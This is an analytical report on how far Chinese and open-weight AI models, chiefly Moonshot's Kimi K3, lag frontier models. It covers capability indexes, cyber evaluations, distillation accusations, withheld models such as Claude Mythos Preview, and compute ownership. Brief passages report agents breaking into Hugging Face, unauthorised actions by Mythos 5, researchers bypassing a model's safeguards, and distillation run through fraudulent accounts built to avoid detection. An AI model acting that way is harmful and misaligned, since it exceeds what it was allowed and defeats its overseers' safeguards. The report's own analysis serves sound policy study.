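When scaling01 wrote, Epoch AI had not yet given K3 an official score, so he estimated one. He first converted K3's Intelligence Index score to Epoch's scale, using models scored on both. A straight-line conversion fitted poorly because the Intelligence Index stops at 100 and Epoch's index has no maximum. Stretching the ends of the Intelligence Index scale cut the average error by 37% and gave K3 a score of 158.3, with an 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0.

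He then replaced this estimate with one calculated directly from benchmark results, some published by Moonshot and some by Epoch AI. The new estimate was 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2, and all the ECI lags in the table use it. The two estimates differ by nearly three points, which equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI has since published its own score for K3, which was 157.3 in its September data, near the midpoint of scaling01's two estimates. This score still places K3 above GPT-5.3 Codex and probably below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change. The American trend line in Epoch's data reached 157.3 in about mid-February 2026, which makes the trend lag about five months instead of six. K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or about four and a half months of progress. With the official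 score, the three ways of measuring the lag on this index put it between four and a half and just over five months.

K3 was also level with Google's best model in those data, so "China is five months behind" and "a Chinese start-up is level with Google" are both accurate. The second is more informative about how many developers are near the frontier.

### The time needed to reach Mythos Preview

scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, as the target for the forward-looking lag. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026 but had not made it generally available, and had published a score for it only on its own version of the capability index. Converting that score to Epoch's scale gave about 161, with a 90% range from 158 to 166.

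The trend line for leading Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Uncertainty in the line alone gives a range from just under 9 to just over 14 months. Trend lines for single developers are steeper, and Moonshot's reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Zhipu's on 31 December, both a little under nine months after the announcement.

These figures of nine to 11 months cover the whole time that Chinese developers need to repeat Anthropic's result, starting in April, when Anthropic announced the model. On the day Moonshot announced K3, the forecast wait was between five and eight months. Counting the nine to 11 months from K3's release in July would add three months to the wait.

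The forecast may be too long, judging by Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November. Raschka matched it to Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which implies that it had already passed the original Fable 5. By scaling01's estimate, Fable 5 was only about a point below Mythos Preview. If K3.1 Pro is as good on Epoch's scale, a Chinese developer came close to the target in seven months. But K3 did better on the Artificial Analysis scales than on Epoch's, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

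### Cybersecurity

K3 did much worse in cybersecurity than in ordinary coding. UK AISI and CAISI tested it before Moonshot released the weights, on two evaluations that compare it with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a test with 41 software flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved the most severe result | not given | 0 | 20 |
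| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading models' average of 76%. K3 closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leaders on the network simulation, but only about 15% of it on the software flaws.

K3 finished the whole simulation once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times. K3's one success is not visible in the averages, but it matters for safety because someone who can run a model repeatedly may need only one. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once a user had given it initial access. The simulation was easier than a well-protected real network because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

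The comparison has other limits. The agencies could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall cyber rating for K3 on a single benchmark. As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without some of their safeguards.

The text of the assessment gives no lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described it as putting K3 about six months behind in an interview with Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A lag of that size fits the results for other open-weight models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test:

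| | 70 short tasks | Long simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with models released 4 months earlier | Level with a model released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with a model released 5 months earlier | Below a weaker model released 7 months earlier |

Open-weight models did relatively worse on the longer tasks. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and because a model may stall in one when it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the security skills. It also did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

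UK AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. But it warned against assuming that the gap would stay this small, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months, for the newer GLM-5.3, comes from different tests, so it does not prove that the gap had widened, but it gives no sign that the gap was still narrowing.

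thezvi passes on three possible explanations for K3's weakness: it learned from a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, its developer left security work out of the training data, or it is worse at complex reasoning. The FrontierMath result favours the third, since there is no obvious reason why safeguards would hold back a model's mathematics.

### Distillation and the accusations against Moonshot

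Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its strict form, the follower learns from the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which requires access to the model itself. Outsiders usually see only the text, but they can still send a closed model many prompts, collect its answers, and train their own model on them. They can also ask the stronger model to grade their model's answers and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

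Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and lists their targets as coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools or operate a computer. Five months later, K3 was strong in much the same areas, though other developers were working on them too.

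The American government followed in April with a general accusation against China-backed groups. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, made a specific one, writing that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). According to CyberScoop, he added that the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

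Moonshot employee Randy Xia responded to the accusation by joking that the company must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and K3 went live on 15 July. Wallstreetcn reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

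Xia's argument is good against the idea that Moonshot made K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but weaker against what Kratsios alleged. In the 37 days after Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, a developer could have used its answers in the last stage of training a model started months before. The dates are also irrelevant to Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned earlier versions of Claude.

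The public evidence for the July accusation was thin. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from the company's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). McGuire told Froman that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes in a style similar to Fable's. That fits the accusation, but a model can also learn such habits from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online.

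### How much of K3 could have come from Claude

A rough calculation shows why distillation cannot replace all of training. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to teach a model language and general knowledge, but it could be a lot for post-training, where a few good examples of how to plan a task or fix a bug can change a model's behaviour.

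thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated K3's pre-training, the long first stage of training, to be about eight months behind the leaders. thezvi's own estimate for the whole model is six months. If both are right, all post-training, including any distillation, made up about two months of the gap. Both numbers are personal judgements, so the difference is only a rough indication of how much post-training helped.

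scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the scores. From some time between August and October 2025, leading Chinese developers improved faster on the Intelligence Index than American ones, despite having less compute. He didn't think much of this as evidence, and rightly. Following a known path is easier than finding a new one, developers can train for the kinds of task that the index contains, and he had picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

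There is also good reason to think that much of K3's ability is Moonshot's own. The company designed a new architecture and trained the largest open-weight model to date. K3 beat Fable 5 on a third of the published benchmarks, which would be surprising if it were only an imitation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had since joined Moonshot's direct competitor OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

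### Whether a dependent follower disperses capability

Whether Moonshot copied some of K3's capabilities hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, because K3 has made its capabilities more widely available either way. Anyone with enough hardware has been able to run the model since 27 July, and neither Moonshot nor Anthropic can withdraw it.

A follower's measured lag can understate the leader's control of the frontier if the follower trains on the leader's answers. Suppose a follower is four months behind with those answers and would be eight months behind without them. The four-month lag is correct, but it depends on the leader continuing to sell access. If the leader blocked the follower's accounts, or kept its best model for its own staff, the lag would grow towards eight months even though the follower had lost no researchers or chips. A developer that relied heavily on distillation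 would also have trouble taking first place, because distillation can't begin until the stronger model is available.

Counts of developers have a related problem. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of learning from its Claude models. If all three rely heavily on Claude, a single decision by Anthropic could slow them all at once, and counting them as three independent competitors would overstate how dispersed the ability to build such models is. Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on Claude. The best test would be how their lag changes after a leader closes off access for several months.

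Each strong open-weight release makes that dependence less important. Other developers can download K3, generate as many answers as their compute allows, and train on its token probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense and is not possible for Claude's customers. A developer cut off from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 could still have trained on the outputs of a model about five months behind theirs.

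## Claude Mythos and models held back from release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on 7 April and released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Public estimates of a follower's lag start from the public release, so they leave out up to 105 days in which Anthropic already had such a model. Counting those days lengthens the lag of Amazon's Ergo from just under six months to just over nine.

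### From staff to partners to the public

The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, then gave staff access to "the first early version". Anthropic may have improved the model before April, so the finished version may not have existed in February. scaling01 used 7 April for this reason, and because outsiders don't know when staff at the other companies first had their models.

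On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic kept the model from the public largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. About 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first partners included Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business. All four companies train their own models, but Anthropic's terms limited their use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work.

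How long the public waited for a model comparable to Mythos Preview depends on which model counts as a match. Fable 5, the obvious candidate, came out 63 days after the Glasswing announcement and was only about a point below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, by scaling01's estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, and its score of about 159 in Epoch AI's May data is also within scaling01's 90% range for Mythos Preview.

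Even in June, Anthropic didn't give the public a comparable model for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards and only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work, while Mythos 5 does far better.

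### Changing the starting date

The table shows two lags recalculated from each of Anthropic's dates. The shortest estimate of Kimi K3's lag was 37 days, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Raschka put Ergo 175 days behind Fable 5 on the Progress Index.

| Starting date | What happened | Kimi K3's lag on 16 July | Ergo's lag on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview | 142 days | 280 days |
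| 7 April | Selected partners got Mythos Preview | 100 days | 238 days |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5 | 37 days | 175 days |

The two earlier dates are valid only if Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as each follower on these indexes. It probably would have, because scaling01 estimated that it was about as good as Fable 5, though he made that estimate for a different index. The extra 105 days matter most when the original lag is short. They increase Ergo's lag by 60% but almost quadruple K3's, so a claim that China is only weeks behind depends heavily on using public release dates.

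Counting Mythos Preview from 24 February adds only nine days to K3's lag on Epoch AI's index, because K3 scored below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March. A withheld model lengthens a backward-looking lag only if it reached the follower's level before any public model did. It has more effect on a forward-looking lag. For example, scaling01's forecast that Chinese developers would need nine to 11 months to match Mythos Preview would be six weeks longer if it started in February.

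The February date can also exaggerate a lag. Moonshot's and Amazon's staff presumably used their own models before release too, so it is misleading to compare the leader's internal date with the follower's release date. A fairer calculation is:

lag between internal models = lag between releases + leader's time in-house − follower's time in-house

Amazon's internal lag would be 250 days if it had kept Ergo in-house for 30 days, or 175 days, the same as the public figure, if both companies had held their models for equally long. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add a month to the gap, but neither has the followers' internal dates.

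The 105 days are also not a standard correction to add to every lag, because Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without selling general access to it.

### Withdrawals and pauses

Governments can also change release dates. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter, the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

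For those 19 days, the best model the public could use was probably GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than a point below Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. The withdrawal therefore had little effect on the score gap between the best available model and its followers. The effect would have been much larger if Anthropic had been far ahead. Lags measured from a model's first release do not reflect such interruptions.

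On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The company objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A model that matched GPT-5.6 on 16 July, the day Moonshot announced K3, would have been 20 days behind the limited release and seven days behind the broad one.

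Developers have also paused training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5.

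A pause in training reduces the leader's actual lead, while a pause in releases reduces only the measured lead. Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and a follower matches it on 1 July. If the leader releases its model immediately, the measured lag is six months. If it waits until 1 May, the measured lag falls to two months, although the follower is no closer. If the leader instead stops training for four months, then finishes and releases the model on 1 May, the follower really is two months behind. Outsiders would see the same release dates in the last two cases.

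scaling01 thought that a pause in releases was the most likely explanation for K3's apparent catch-up. He argued that American developers were holding back their strongest models because they didn't know what the government would allow, and presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 47 days after K3's announcement. That fits his explanation but doesn't show that the model was ready in July. Withheld models also can't explain K3's lag on Epoch AI's index, because public models had already passed its level months earlier.

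At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If other leaders did the same, followers would start to close the score gap as soon as they released better models. The backward-looking lag would change later, because Anthropic's pause can't shorten a follower's measured lag until that follower passes Claude Fable 5.2. In early December, Fable 5.2 was still 31 points ahead of the best open-weight model on Raschka's scale.

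### Whether a short lead grows

A lead of a few months could matter more than it seems because a developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments, and so finish the next model sooner. If each model speeds up research more than the last, a small lead can grow into a large one.

METR reported in November 2026 that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to about a 2.2-fold difference in time horizon (2^(4/3.6)), and the 105 days between 24 February and 9 June correspond to a 1.9-fold difference. Ergo's lag would correspond to a threefold difference if it started from Fable 5's release and an almost sixfold difference if it started from staff access to Mythos Preview. These conversions are rough because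 METR mostly tests software tasks and Raschka measured Ergo's lag on a broader index.

Even if the follower's lag in months stays constant, the difference in task length grows. Suppose the leader's model can do ten-hour tasks and the follower's can do five-hour ones. If both lengths double every 3.6 months, after a year they are ten times as long, at 100 and 50 hours. The ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from five hours to 50.

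A model that can do longer tasks does not speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, but the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. In a separate survey, only one of 18 staff members thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

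Anthropic's models had started improving faster, however. On its own version of Epoch AI's index, the rate of improvement leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.9 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that they came from human research, not AI assistance, but it did not disclose the details. It added that the trend reflected help from earlier models, so any boost from Mythos Preview would show up only in later ones. In June, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and said that METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with its assessment.

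A simple formula shows how much a period of exclusive use could add to a lead:

extra lead = time in-house × (leader's research speed ÷ rival's research speed − 1)

If a private model makes the leader's research 10% faster than a rival's, the leader gains about ten days over a 105-day period. A 50% advantage adds 52 days, and a 100% advantage adds 105. Rivals also use AI, so the leader's speed advantage over them is smaller than its advantage over working without AI. If Anthropic's estimates are right, its head start with Mythos Preview probably added a few weeks at most. A stronger model, or several such periods in a row, could add much more.

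A developer can keep its advantage even after releasing a model. Fable 5's filters also cover work on frontier AI development, such as building large-scale training systems and designing AI chips, and are meant to block distillation. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker. But its own researchers use Mythos 5, so Anthropic keeps an advantage in work that could extend its lead, even though the public has nearly the same capability as measured by an index.

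Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effects of delaying this internal use. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei also said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In both cases, white-collar automation is delayed by more than the wait itself, as one would expect if each model helps to build the next.

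Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, a six-week pre-training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The delay could therefore let followers gain six weeks in release dates while slowing the leader's research only slightly. All of Lifland's figures are medians of very wide distributions and are conditional on AI being able to take over AI research.

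The public record doesn't yet show a lead growing without limit. Open-weight models have stayed between three and seven months behind on Epoch AI's index since January 2025. Followers can copy methods and learn from the leaders' outputs, which makes it harder for a lead to compound. But a growing internal lead would not appear in those figures if the leaders also held their models back for longer.

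### Political power and the pace of adoption

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), considers what a small group could do with such a lead. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could replace some of those people, and that the danger is greater if a few leaders have exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues (2025) at the safety group Apollo Research, argues that if a developer automates its own research with unreleased models, it could gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed.

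Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a few months of exclusive access may matter little, because most organisations would need much longer to put the model to use.

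Which view fits better depends on how many people have to change what they do. Transforming medicine requires hospitals, regulators and doctors to adapt, but a cyberattack may need only a few users and a capable model. Project Glasswing shows how much a small group can do quickly. By early June, less than two months after the announcement, its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Fixing them is slower and depends on the people who maintain the software.

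### Disclosure and current law

Outsiders could measure most of the hidden lead if the developer disclosed when staff first had broad use of each new model and how the model scored on a public index at that time. Followers would have to disclose the same facts for a fair comparison. Publishing them when the model is released would tell competitors little, but outsiders would learn the size of the lead only afterwards. For models that are never released, disclosure would need a deadline, such as 90 days after staff first use them. To judge whether the lead was growing, outsiders would also need to know how much computing power the developer used to run the model for its own research.

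Anthropic published more about Mythos Preview than companies usually do about an unreleased model, but not enough for a precise comparison. It based its score for the model mostly on internal benchmarks and warned that the score wasn't directly comparable with those on Epoch AI's index. The 90% range of scaling01's conversion is eight points wide, equivalent to almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate, or twice the 105 days in question. Epoch AI tested the model before the announcement, so it might have been able to publish a score if Anthropic had agreed.

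None of the main AI laws requires developers to publish both facts. California's SB 53 comes closest to covering internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make the model available to others. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. That threshold measures training compute, which is a poor guide to when staff first had a particular capability.

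The American government may know more than the public about unreleased models. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls for independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees. They could check when staff first used a model and how it scored, even if the company never released it.

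## Moonshot's capacity shortage and who can run models at scale

A developer can also release a model and then find that it has too few chips to meet demand. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, a few days after it launched Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections. Moonshot kept its available computing power for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. The shortage did not affect the estimates of K3's lag, because a benchmark needs only one working copy of a model.

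*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) linked the pause to China's wider difficulties with AI chips. A few days of excess demand are weak evidence of such difficulties, since any company can underestimate interest in a new product. Estimates of who owns and uses the world's AI chips are better evidence.

### Running one copy and running thousands

An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of K3 needs at least 20 H100s to hold its 1.56 terabytes of weights. Each copy can work on many requests at once, but the number is limited. A company with 200 of these chips could run at most ten copies and a company with a million could run 50,000, though both would get the same benchmark scores.

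Computing capacity also affects how quickly a developer can improve its models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly equally between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer with few chips has to take them from one of these uses to expand the other. Turning users away also slows improvement if their work helps to train the next model. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that access to real-world use has become more important to progress as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. It also says that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one widely.

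Some dangerous uses, however, need very little capacity. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A chip shortage that would stop a company from offering an AI assistant to a hundred million people would not stop someone with a few thousand dollars from building such attacks.

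### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare chips to an H100 by how many operations they can perform per second. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that capacity came from chips Google designed. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

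The owners are often not the developers. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI therefore estimates separately how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
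| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world's capacity, the five used around 30% of it. The rest went to other developers, cloud customers, and products such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

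Compute can be divided into shares, so the HHI works here as it does not for capability. The table compares it with the result for Epoch AI's 2025 list of large models:

| What is measured | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, by developer, mid-2025 | 24% | 1,368 | 7.3 |
| Compute used by the five leading developers, December 2025 | 28% | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
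| All AI compute, by owner, end of 2025 | 25% | about 1,150 to 1,850 | 5.4 to 8.7 |

The HHI for owners is a range because it depends on how the 46% owned by the four top-five owners other than Google is split among them. It is lowest if they have equal shares and highest if one owns as much as Google and another almost as much. The range also assumes that nobody outside the top five owns more than 5%.

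The figure of 4.5 covers only five developers, so it could be too low. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. If Chinese developers had used all of it, the effective number would have risen to between 5.4 and 6.1, depending on how many of them shared it. That is still below the 7.3 obtained by counting models.

The contrast with Arena's leaderboard, which is based on users' votes on single answers, is sharper. In November 2026, eight developers were within 50 points of the leader, and four of them (Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi) were Chinese. Less than a year earlier, Chinese companies had owned about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power.

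These estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and capacity that Chinese companies rented abroad. The H100-equivalent is also a better unit for training than for serving users, as Epoch AI notes, because running a model often depends more on a chip's memory than on its arithmetic speed.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI also tracks where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. By that measure, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The Taiwanese news site Yam reported that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful.

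Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to measure the rooftop cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. From that they estimated how much power the computers inside could use, and then how many Huawei chips would fill the buildings. Three of the four buildings suited to AI appeared to be operating, with about 113,000 chips.

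Those chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 could run many more copies of the same open-weight model. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

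China's main problem is the supply of advanced chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than NVIDIA. China looks much stronger when measured by the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But those totals include data centres that do no AI work, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than NVIDIA's.

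### When other companies host the model

Moonshot published K3's weights eight days after it suspended new subscriptions. Customers it had no capacity to serve could then use K3 through other companies. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that open weights let a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for.

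Much of that capacity is American. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. One American host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that is twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because it compares August with March and leaves out ChatGPT, but it shows that hosted open-weight models are no longer a minor part of the market.

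Most open-weight models get little of this use. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes their adoption as "brutally concentrated", with only the most successful models attracting users. It counts just four substantial providers of closed models, while many more developers release open ones. The number of open-weight developers is therefore a poor guide to how many have a meaningful share of users.

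Third-party hosting takes some control away from the developer, because a customer who dislikes Moonshot's prices or rules can use K3 through another company. Moonshot keeps some influence over the largest hosts, since companies that serve K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with it, according to Bresnick.

Whether control disperses or moves to the chip owners depends on how much computing a user needs. A university or a criminal group that can get about 20 suitable chips can run K3 without anyone's continuing permission, so open weights spread capability to users like these. A company that needs to run thousands of copies has to rent capacity. It may have 16 hosts to choose from, but hosts often rent from larger companies, and five companies own most of the world's supply. If two hosts use the same cloud provider, an outage or a change in its rules can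 affect both.

Governments can also restrict access to chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. The rule could leave Moonshot with less capacity of its own, while American hosts continue to serve its models on American chips.

### Counting independent developers

Shareholdings and cloud contracts connect many of the leading developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Google held 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in it. In China, Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had acquired about 36% of Moonshot, though later investors may have reduced that share.

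Large companies also rent computing capacity from one another. Meta has agreed to rent capacity from Google. xAI once owned most of the chips it used, which was unusual for a company that only developed AI. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI did not change the number of developers, because SpaceX had no large model of its own. But SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's competitors.

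A loose rule of independence joins two developers only if the same owner controls both. A strict rule also joins them if one owns a large stake in the other or is one of its main suppliers of computing power, or if another company has such a link to both. The rules give these results for three groups of developers:

| Group | Loose rule | Strict rule | Developers joined by the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
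| Epoch AI's five leading developers | 5 | 4 | Google and Anthropic |
| Developers on Epoch AI's 2025 list | 12 | 10 | Google and Anthropic; OpenAI and Inflection |
| Developers within 50 points of Arena's leader, November 2026 | 8 | 6 | Google and Anthropic; Alibaba and Moonshot |

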